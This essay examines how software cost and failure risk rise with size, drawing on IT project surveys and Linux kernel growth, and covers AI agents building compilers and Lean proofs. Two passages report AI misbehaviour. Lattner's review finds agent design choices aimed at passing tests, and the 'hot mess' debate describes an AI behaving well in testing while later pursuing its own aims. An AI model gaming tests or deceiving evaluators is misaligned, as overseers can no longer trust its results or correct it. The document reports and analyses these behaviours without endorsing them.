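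*The Impact of Size and Volatility on IT Project Performance* (2007), a British survey of 412 experienced project managers, gives a fairer comparison because it did not start from projects in trouble. The managers' projects went over budget by 13% on average. Only 9% were abandoned, and 67% came close to their targets or beat them. The risk of underperforming was 25% for projects of up to 24 person-months, 50% for those of 500 to 1,000, and 75% for those of 1,000 to 2,400. The survey found no successes among projects above 2,400 person-months, the equivalent of 200 people working for a year.

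This is weak evidence of a threshold, because the survey included few projects of that size. It also defined success as staying close to the planned budget, schedule and scope, so a useful system that arrived a year late counted as underperforming. Across the whole sample, each extra 1,000 person-months was associated with a further 8% on the budget overrun, which is a steady rise. The 7% of projects that clearly beat their budgets and delivered more than planned were larger on average than the ordinary successes.

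Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported in 2011 that 1,471 IT projects had overrun their budgets by 27% on average, but one in six had overrun by about 200%. In 2022, they and four colleagues found that overruns in a sample of 5,392 projects followed a power law, which means that enormous overruns are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. They suggested that the cause is coupling between components, where a problem in one can force changes in others, which force further changes. A simulation of such chain reactions produced a similar pattern. If they are right, coupling makes the cost of a large project hard to predict, and occasionally ruinous, without making the project impossible.

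### Programs that keep growing

If Turski's formula were right, large programs would grow more and more slowly. Researchers have tested this on Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read. Its kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and runs other programs, has been growing since 1991.

Godfrey and Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, examined 96 versions of the kernel up to January 2000 and expected to find growth slowing down. They found it speeding up. Leaving out comments and blank lines, the number of lines fitted the formula

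Y = 0.21X² + 252X + 90,055

where X is the number of days since version 1.0 appeared in March 1994. By this formula, programmers were adding about 250 lines a day at the start and about 1,150 a day almost six years later. The kernel then had 2.2 million lines, including comments and blank lines.

Israeli and Feitelson followed the Linux kernel through 810 versions up to 2008. Its growth kept accelerating until about 2003 and was closer to linear after that. By early 2025 the kernel had passed 40 million lines, close to the roughly 42 million that the formula from 2000 would have predicted with comments and blank lines added back. The match must be partly luck, but growth has clearly not stalled.

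The Linux kernel's credits listed just over 300 people in January 2000, and about 2,000 now contribute to each release. Nobody has reliable records of how many hours they work, so the kernel's growth is better evidence against a limit on software size than against a rise in the work needed per line.

The kernel is also less complex than its number of lines suggests. In 2000, more than 60% of it was drivers, programs that operate particular devices such as network cards. Drivers are largely independent of one another, and most computers need only a few. Godfrey and Tu estimated that any working copy of the kernel would include only 15 to 50% of the source files.

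Israeli and Feitelson also measured how hard the code is to follow by counting the points at which each function (a named piece of a program) can branch. Adding one to this count gives the function's cyclomatic complexity. The median complexity fell from 4 in 1994 to 2 from 2003 onwards, mainly because programmers added many small functions. Over the same period, the number of functions scoring 50 or more, a level classed as "untestable" in one standard, rose from 15 to about 400. Programmers still had to maintain all of these functions, though they made up less than 0.6% of the total.

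Studies of other programs also give Lehman's law only partial support. Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011), in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, tested all eight of Lehman's laws on 705 releases of nine programs, with a combined history of 108 years. Only the laws that programs keep changing and keep growing held for all nine. Tests based on defect counts did not confirm declining quality in any program.

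Neamtiu and colleagues also counted the pairs of modules that share data either module can change. The number of such pairs rose in all nine programs, but in eight of them it fell as a share of all possible pairs, N(N − 1)/2 for N modules. They took the falling share as a sign that relative complexity was falling.

A falling share is weak evidence of that, though. Suppose a program grows from 100 modules to 200, and the number of coupled pairs triples from 990 to 2,970. The share falls from 20% to 15% because the number of possible pairs quadruples. But the average module is now coupled to about 30 others instead of 20, and in May's criterion, a high number of links per part makes a system unstable.

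In *Studying the evolution of PHP web applications*, Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou (2016) examined 30 projects written in PHP, a programming language for websites. Complexity per line fell in 12 of them, rose in 6 and showed no clear trend in the other 12. They concluded that the law of increasing complexity does not hold in practice for such programs, but acknowledged that careful maintenance may have kept complexity down.

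### A threshold or a rising cost

Most of these programs come from samples that favour survivors. Neamtiu and colleagues chose programs with at least five years of releases and recent maintenance. The PHP projects had to have at least five releases, and Amanatidis and Chatzigeorgiou chose the large ones partly because developers recommended them for their quality. A program that had become too complex to maintain would seldom have qualified. Jones's sample, by contrast, is biased towards projects in trouble.

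These programs are a poor guide to what a typical project costs or how often one fails, because they are the ones that survived. But a single working program of 40 million lines still shows that any hard limit on length must be higher, however many other programs failed. Linux is weaker evidence about coupling, because its drivers are independent of one another. A program of the same length in which every part depended on many others might be impossible to maintain.

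A second attempt at a large software project can succeed after the first fails, which suggests that size itself did not stop the first. In 2005 the FBI abandoned its Virtual Case File, an electronic system for managing investigations, after spending about $170 million on it. Its replacement, Sentinel, was also late and expensive, but it went into full use in 2012.

Godfrey and Tu report that around 2000, the maintainers of the programming language Perl thought its core had become almost unmaintainable. They set out to redesign it. The redesign took 15 years and led to a separate language, now called Raku. Other programmers kept maintaining the old core, which still receives new versions.

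The evidence therefore fits a gradual rise in cost and risk of failure much better than a common size limit. Some projects succeed while others of the same size fail, and the failure rate climbs gradually with size. The main exception is the empty top category in the British survey, but it concerns projects that missed their plans rather than systems that could not work.

### How engineers contain complexity

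How fast a project's cost rises with size depends heavily on how engineers divide the work. Herbert Simon illustrated this with two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches from 1,000 parts. Tempus adds the parts one by one, and if he puts an unfinished watch down to answer the telephone, it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the unit he is assembling.

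Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either watchmaker adds a piece. The probability that Tempus makes 1,000 additions in a row without an interruption is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora completes a unit of ten with a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and needs 111 units for each watch: 100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself. Getting n additions in a row without an interruption takes an average of (0.99⁻ⁿ − 1)/0.01 additions. Tempus therefore needs about 2.3 million additions per watch, while Hora needs about 10.6 per unit, or about 1,170 per watch.

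Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as fast. (Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000.) If each addition takes a minute, Hora finishes a watch in 20 hours and Tempus in more than four years of continuous work. With 10,000 parts, Hora would need about ten times as long, because his time per part stays steady, while Tempus would never finish. Although both are building the same watch, Tempus's method puts something close to a hard limit on its size. Testing May's blocks of species one at a time saves work in a similar way.

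In a large program, a change in one place can break code somewhere else. Programmers limit this risk by giving each module an interface, a fixed list of the requests that other code may make of it. They can then rewrite the inside of the module without disturbing the rest of the program, as long as it still handles those requests correctly. In the nine programs that Neamtiu and colleagues studied, interfaces changed about a tenth as often as the code behind them. Godfrey and German describe how simpler interfaces inside Linux reduced what someone writing a driver needs to know about the rest of the kernel. Adding a directory of sound software to Linux in 2002 had little effect on other parts. A badly designed interface has the opposite effect, because programmers have to keep working around it.

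Testing catches many of the mistakes that get past these boundaries. Programmers rerun old tests after each change, so they can find damage to distant code before users do. Several kinds of check work better than one. Jones's article on early sizing compares forecasts, made with his own estimating method, for two ways of building a system of 10,000 function points. In the worse case, developers start with about 60,000 defects, remove half before testing and 80% of the remainder during it, and deliver the system with 6,000 left. In the better case, they start with 50,000, remove 90% by inspecting designs and code and 90% of the rest in testing, and deliver the system with fewer than 500. They also finish in 35 months instead of 52.

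Sometimes the best remedy is to rewrite a piece of code. The most complicated function that Israeli and Feitelson found in Linux handled requests to devices through a long list of special cases, and its cyclomatic complexity reached almost 600. In 2000, programmers replaced the list in the development version with a lookup table, which reduced the function's complexity to 6. Such a rewrite is practical when the code has a clear boundary, but replacing an entire system, as Perl's maintainers tried to do, can take many years.

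Unlike testing, formal verification proves mathematically that a program does what its specification requires for every possible input. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced such a proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 11 person-years, not counting the tools they had to develop first, compared with about two person-years to design and write the kernel. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that the specification described what people wanted. At the same rate, proving the whole Linux kernel correct would take tens of thousands of person-years, so engineers have mostly used formal verification for small programs that much else depends on.

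## How AI agents cope with the complexity of what they build

People wrote all the programs in those studies. AI agents now write large programs too, and they don't share all of a human team's limits. A developer can start a thousand agents in minutes, but each one begins a session with no memory of earlier sessions beyond what agents wrote down in them. If large programs become hard to change because people forget things and struggle to keep one another informed, agents might start to have difficulty with programs of a very different size.

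### A C compiler in two weeks

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an early test from February 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked 16 agents to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines for just under $20,000. The compiler could compile Linux into a working system for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard test suites.

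The agents had no manager. Each one claimed a task by saving a small file with the task's name, so the others had to pick a different one. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. But compiling Linux was one giant task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the Linux files, leaving a random selection of the rest to the new compiler. If the resulting system failed, the new compiler had miscompiled something in its selection, so different agents could look for different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, so the agents also had to search through pairs.

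Near the end, new features and fixes frequently broke working code, much as Brooks expected of an ageing program. Carlini added automatic tests to block such changes, but could not get the agents to fix several remaining faults. For example, x86 computers start Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so the agents used GCC for that stage instead. Carlini concluded that the project had "nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities".

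The Linux kernel is 400 times as long as this compiler and people still add to it, so the agents got into difficulty at a much smaller size. But that limit was rising quickly. Carlini had given earlier models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any big real program. About nine months after Opus 4 came out, Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Some of that gain may be due to better tests and organisation, which took up most of Carlini's effort.

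Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, read the compiler's code and history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls it "a competent textbook implementation" with a sound overall structure. But several design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests instead of solving the general problem, and Lattner expected the compiler to do badly on programs outside the tests. Lattner also found nothing new in the design. That makes the project a favourable case for AI, because the model had learned from decades of existing compilers and the agents could always check whether their code worked.

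### Agents that have to live with their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that removes both advantages. It has 36 programming problems, divided into a total of 196 checkpoints that the agent receives one at a time. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches for patterns in the code's structure, and automatic corrections. The agent isn't told about later checkpoints, never sees the tests, and has to build on the code it wrote for the previous checkpoint. An agent that assumed every file would be in Python will therefore have a lot to rewrite when other languages are added.

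None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. This scoring is harsh because old tests carry forward, so one unrepaired mistake at the second checkpoint fails every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests of newly requested features at 28.1% of checkpoints, and all the tests of behaviour that the instructions spelled out at 66.8%.

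Orlanski and colleagues also measured code quality in two ways. One is structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. To calculate it, they give each function a mass, which is its cyclomatic complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10.

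Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, and one large function with a complexity of 20 and 64 lines. The small ones have a mass of 16 each, or 160 together, and the large one also has a mass of 160, so erosion is 50%. If an agent adds the next feature to the large function, and it grows to a complexity of 30 and 100 lines, its mass rises to 300 and erosion to 65%. Verbosity, the other measure, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

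Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average program began with 3.6 functions of complexity 10 or more and ended with 23.7. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the agent added a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options instead of writing shared code to handle them. From the start of a problem to the end, the cost of a checkpoint more than doubled, and the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Decaying code may not explain the whole fall, since later features may also be harder.

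For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues took the same measurements in 473 public Python projects, mostly written by people, at up to 30 points in each project's history:

| | Agents | Public projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step, in percentage points | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step, in percentage points | 1.4 | 0.2 |
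| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

People's code also decays, as Lehman's law predicts, but more slowly. The rates are only roughly comparable because the steps differ in size. A checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, while the public projects were often far larger and had much longer histories. The difference in overall verbosity is harder to attribute to these factors, since only 18 of the 473 public projects were as verbose as the agents' average.

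When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, erosion in the code of three OpenAI models was 34 to 58% lower. GPT-5.4's code improved over the course of a problem, but the other two models' code kept decaying from its better starting point. The tidier code did not pass more tests, and GPT-5.5's score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. This is a reason to doubt that erosion was the main cause of the agents' failures, at least over problems with three to eight checkpoints, though messy code may do most of its damage later.

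Newer models did not always write cleaner code. Average erosion fell from 73% with GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% with GPT-5.5, but it rose from 70% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% with Opus 4.7.

There is little evidence yet about the models of late 2026. Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink* (2026) reports a test on six of the problems, with 30 checkpoints in total. Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol each passed ten checkpoints (33.3%), more than twice GPT-5.5's rate, but the six problems may have been easier than average. Every model still accumulated defects. Dex Horthy, who presented the results, did not describe them as conclusive. He runs HumanLayer, which sells tools for managing coding agents.

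HumanLayer had also let agents build some of its own software for three or four months with little supervision. It left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover from it. They did not, and the company abandoned the software at 30,000 to 40,000 lines.

### Proofs with millions of lines

In mathematics, agents have built things hundreds of times larger. They write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which Alpöge found with Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

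The proof's files depend heavily on one another. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, every file except the last is used by some other file, and the longest chain of files that each rely on the one before has 203 links. If every file in that chain had a 1% chance of containing a mistake, the whole chain would have only a 13% chance of being free of mistakes. Yet the proof is correct, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checking program checked all of it in under 28 minutes.

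The proof was much longer than it needed to be. A Chinese news report, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), describes how volunteers first tried to shorten it with software that deletes unused code. They could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version did not compile. The final argument took up 6.6% of the lines, and most of the rest built the mathematical tools it relied on.

But on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite of about 76,000 lines, roughly a two-hundredth of the original's length. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked it and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it proves exactly the same theorems and that six checking programs accepted it.

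More than 99% of the original's length was what Brooks calls accidental complexity, so the size of something agents have built is a poor guide to how complex it had to be. The rewrite also shows that agents can both produce sprawling code and help clear it up, though here experts directed them and they could use a program to check at any moment whether the theorems still held.

Mathematicians knew that the proof was right before any of them could follow it from beginning to end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the original argument ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The second draft, from 22 November, had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

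### What automatic checking changes

Lean finds a mistake at the step where it occurs, before other steps rely on it, so errors do not multiply along a chain as they do in an unchecked task. Each theorem is also an almost perfect interface, because an agent can use it without knowing how another agent proved it. Adding a theorem cannot make an old one false, whereas adding a feature to a program can easily break existing features. A proof of 17 million lines therefore has no close equivalent of the trouble that stopped Carlini's agents at 100,000 lines.

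People still have to make sure the computer has checked the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The post's version is stated for natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

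Longer statements are harder to check by eye. One AI-written proof of a theorem that classifies the basic building blocks of symmetry depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because experts had already vetted it in Mathlib.

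Checking programs can have bugs as well. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bug that made a very short bogus proof of the theorem look valid. Lean's developers have since fixed it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during the year. The Lean community responded by encouraging people to write many separate checkers, and there are now 36. Separately written programs can share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's students showed, so Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

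Nobody can check a program's design in the same way. Tests can confirm that a search tool finds the right lines today, but not that its structure will suit next year's requests. By the time anyone knows what those requests are, a lot of other code may rely on that structure. As Lattner puts it, "good design is hard to quantify". An agent told to aim for a low erosion score can lower it by chopping a long function into arbitrary pieces, which makes the program no easier to change.

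The missing check probably explains much of why the agents did better on proofs than on SlopCodeBench. The proof projects also had stronger models and far more money, which may explain some of the difference. A SlopCodeBench checkpoint cost an average of $0.20 to $3.17, depending on the model.

### When more agents help

Automatic checking alone does not get agents to work together. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines in 11 days. Anthropic reports that several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. *Prove2Me* (2026), by Columbia University's DAPLab, reports that the agents also duplicated one another's work. DAPLab's platform solved the coordination problem.

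The platform, Prove2Me, keeps a map of which theorems depend on which, so an agent can see what to prove next. It stores each theorem's statement separately from its proof, with a plain English description that other agents can search. A researcher occasionally told the agents which theorem to prioritize. The finished proof is correct but untidy, and according to Anthropic's own guide, most of it is not yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib.

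Whether a team beats a single agent depends mainly on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 experiments, with the same tools and the same total amount of computing for each. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the ones before, every kind of team scored 39 to 70% lower than one agent. Splitting the computing among several agents left each with less for its own reasoning, and the agents had to compress what they knew into short messages.

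Errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked independently and nobody checked their results before combining them, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator checked the work first.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen results on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. If that holds generally, teams of agents will stop being useful for one task after another as models improve, and will help mainly with problems that are still hard. The 45% figure is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it accounts for about 37% of the variation in the results.

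*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) is the closest test of Brooks's argument about team size. The researchers had between 1 and 32 agents build the same web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. Each agent used the fewest tokens when there were about eight agents, and token use per agent rose beyond that. They interpret this as the point where the burden of coordination dominates.

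But tokens per agent is an odd measure of efficiency. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens to build an application and a team of eight uses 50,000 each, the team uses half as many tokens per agent but four times as many in total. In these experiments, the total always rose with team size. Larger teams would have had to deliver better or faster work to justify the extra tokens, and this part of the study measured neither quality nor speed.

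OpenAI used a far larger team on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that about 10,000 agents worked in parallel for 88 hours in September 2026. They proved that a fluid starting at rest, with only a smooth force acting on it, can still develop a singularity, a point where its motion stops being smooth. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

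The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, more than 900 times as many as Carlini's team. Brooks worried about the n(n − 1)/2 possible links in a team of n, which comes to about 50 million pairs for ten thousand agents. If each message went from one agent to one other, at least 94% of those pairs never had direct contact.

A search for a proof suits such a large team because agents can follow different leads and only one has to succeed. These agents also had a good idea of where to look. A reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) pointed out that mathematicians had already solved similar, simpler problems and had a promising approach to this one. The same reader doubted that OpenAI would spend as much on P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science, where nobody yet knows which approach the agents should try.

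## Whether more capable AI fails less predictably

Voting among an agent's repeated attempts helps only if they don't all make the same mistake, so it matters whether an agent that fails once would fail the same way again.

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then at Google, proposed the "hot mess" hypothesis, that behaviour becomes more erratic as intelligence increases. Sohl-Dickstein expected this because more intelligent systems are more complex, which makes it harder for them to meet the strict constraint of acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal. People, for example, are apparently the cleverest animals, yet they constantly undermine their own plans. The hypothesis challenges a well-known fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would relentlessly pursue a slightly wrong goal, with disastrous results.

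If the hypothesis is right, complexity makes intelligent machines harder to predict. Engineers would then have less control over these machines, but they might still be able to build them.

### Ranking sixty minds

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, first tested the idea with a survey. Four people listed 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them the hypothesis. Within every category, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

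The survey measured the opinions of a small group of Sohl-Dickstein's acquaintances with similar scientific training. They largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. The choice of entries may also have produced part of the pattern. An organisation can become well known by being clever or by being single-minded, so a list of famous ones will include few that are neither. The two qualities will then seem to conflict even if they are unrelated.

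The raters' instructions also mixed several meanings of coherence. Raters had to consider whether a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour, and also whether the entity undermines itself. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that these two tests can give different results. By the first test a thermostat is more coherent than Google, but this may only mean that Google can pursue many complicated goals at once. The commenter's example of real self-defeat was a person who keeps making the same commitment and abandoning it.

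### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues measured real models rather than relying on opinions. They split each model's error into bias (what the model gets wrong on average) and variance (how much its attempts differ from one another).

Suppose a model writes code for the same task ten times, and the code passes a test six times. Score each pass as 1 and each failure as 0. The average score is 0.6, which is 0.4 short of the target, and squaring that shortfall gives 0.16. The attempts also scatter around their average, and their mean squared distance from 0.6 is 0.24. The two numbers add up to the failure rate of 0.40:

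error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so here it is 0.24/0.40, or 60%. It ranges from 0%, where the model makes the same errors every time, to 100%, where its average result is right and all the error comes from variation around that average.

For a single test that code either passes or fails, error-incoherence equals the success rate. A model that passes nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 90%, so a high value can be a sign of competence. Over many tests, error-incoherence falls if the remaining failures are mostly on tests that the model never passes.

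Because the measure is a ratio, it can rise while every kind of error becomes smaller:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Bias² | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| Error-incoherence | 50% | 90% |

The stronger model would be the better choice for almost any job, because it has a tenth of the error and its variance is 82% lower. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias² is lower by even more, 98%.

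### Longer reasoning and larger models

The study tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. These were leading models in the summer of 2025 but are well behind those of late 2026. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI would respond to being disconnected or retrained. Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the models made three attempts with each of ten sets of sample questions in the prompt, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

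Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning on every kind of task. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the rise. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each science question into a shorter and a longer half. The halves were about equally accurate, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence. They found the same for software repairs when they split the attempts by number of actions.

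Model size had a less consistent effect. The researchers grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On the easiest questions, error-incoherence fell as model size increased. On the hardest, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. On those questions, error-incoherence also tended to rise with size in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3. Overall, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

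Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias hardly changed. Averaging ten attempts by the weaker model in the table would reduce its variance from 0.10 to 0.01. Its total error would still be 0.11, nearly all of it bias, and its error-incoherence would be 9%. Voting has the same limit when copies share a mistake. Averaging is also often impossible for an agent whose actions cannot be undone.

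Giving the models a larger reasoning budget also reduced error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4. This does not contradict the result for long attempts. A larger budget may give a model more chance to correct itself, while an unusually long attempt within the same budget may mean the model is struggling.

In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. Larger networks ended closer to that point, but the bias in where they ended fell much faster with size than the variance did. Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. RobertM objects that the small networks missed the lowest point because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal.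 That seems right, so the experiment is little evidence about whether a capable AI would adopt the wrong goal.

### The dispute over "coherence"

The first version of the paper called its measure "incoherence", and much of the argument on LessWrong was about that word. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, so it scores as extremely incoherent, although it is hardly ever wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question scores as perfectly coherent. A commenter compared the paper to a mistake described in a 1976 essay, in which researchers name a technical quantity after a familiar human trait and then announce discoveries about the trait.

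One researcher accepted part of this criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, noting that coherence can also mean making few errors, or making errors that fit together within one attempt, and that the paper had studied neither. *From drift to hot mess failures*, a later LessWrong post, adopts the narrower label. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" for the measure.

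Another commenter thought the result for harder tasks was trivial because models make more mistakes on them, but a model can make more mistakes without varying more if it gives the same wrong answer every time. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* makes a better objection to the comparison of long and short attempts. For many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. The extra variety would then come from the questions, not the models. The correlation would still help predict which attempts will be erratic, but it would not show that long reasoning makes models erratic.

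RobertM also accused the paper of emphasising results that supported its argument. In Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance of evidence depends on how much weight each experiment gets, since the survey and the valley experiment both linked greater ability with less coherence. Those two are the weakest evidence, though, because the survey collected opinions and the valley experiment used tiny networks. The results from language models are mixed, and the revised blog post about the paper acknowledges "an inconsistent relationship".

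Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, writing that the team had put it together "much more hastily than the paper" and that parts of it were sloppy. The team revised the post to say that error-incoherence is separate from a model's total error. They also changed the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent", and now call the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence".

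The larger disagreement is over what this implies for superintelligence. RobertM argues that the paper ignores an AI that behaves well during testing and pursues its own aims later. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such an AI fits the framework, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which is bias. Both can be right, because the framework has a category for this failure, but a test would not detect it if the AI gave the right answers throughout.

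Incoherence would not make a powerful AI harmless, either. One commenter on RobertM's post granted that a worm may be more coherent than a human, and a human more coherent than the first superintelligence, but argued that a young civilisation of orcas would still be safer living next to the worm than next to either of the others.

### Tests on later models

Later studies cover newer models, but they measure consistency in other ways. The most recent, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), gave 18 models 544 simple tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It used only tasks that at least one earlier model sometimes failed, and each model tried each task six times. The tasks come in families of four close variants, and on the strictest score a model gets credit for a family only if it succeeds on four attempts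 at every variant. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts and scored 92.4% on families. The figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, were 68.7% and 18.6%.

The published averages also indicate how often failures repeat. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 2.2% of single attempts and had a 2.1% chance of failing a task four times in a row, so nearly all its errors were on tasks it kept getting wrong. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 31.3% and 16.4%, so four failures in a row were about half as likely as one. For the other 16 models, this ratio was between 56% and 71%, with no clear trend as accuracy increased. GPT-6.2 Astra's figure depends on only about a dozen tasks, but these averages give no evidence that better models fail more randomly on easy tasks.

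Failures were much less consistent from one variant to the next. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four variants and solved the other three every time. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Someone who has watched a model solve three variants of a task may have no reason to expect trouble with the fourth, even if the model fails it every time. Error-incoherence doesn't measure this unpredictability, because it compares attempts at the same question.

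Some results do fit the hot mess hypothesis. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times each on research tasks and simulated customer service. The models ranged from early 2024 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. But the consistency measure gives a perfect score to a model that fails every time, so a weak model can score well.

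In another respect, the newer models were more predictable. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. The newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Their confidence ratings also generally distinguished successes from failures better on the customer service tasks, but not noticeably better on the research tasks.

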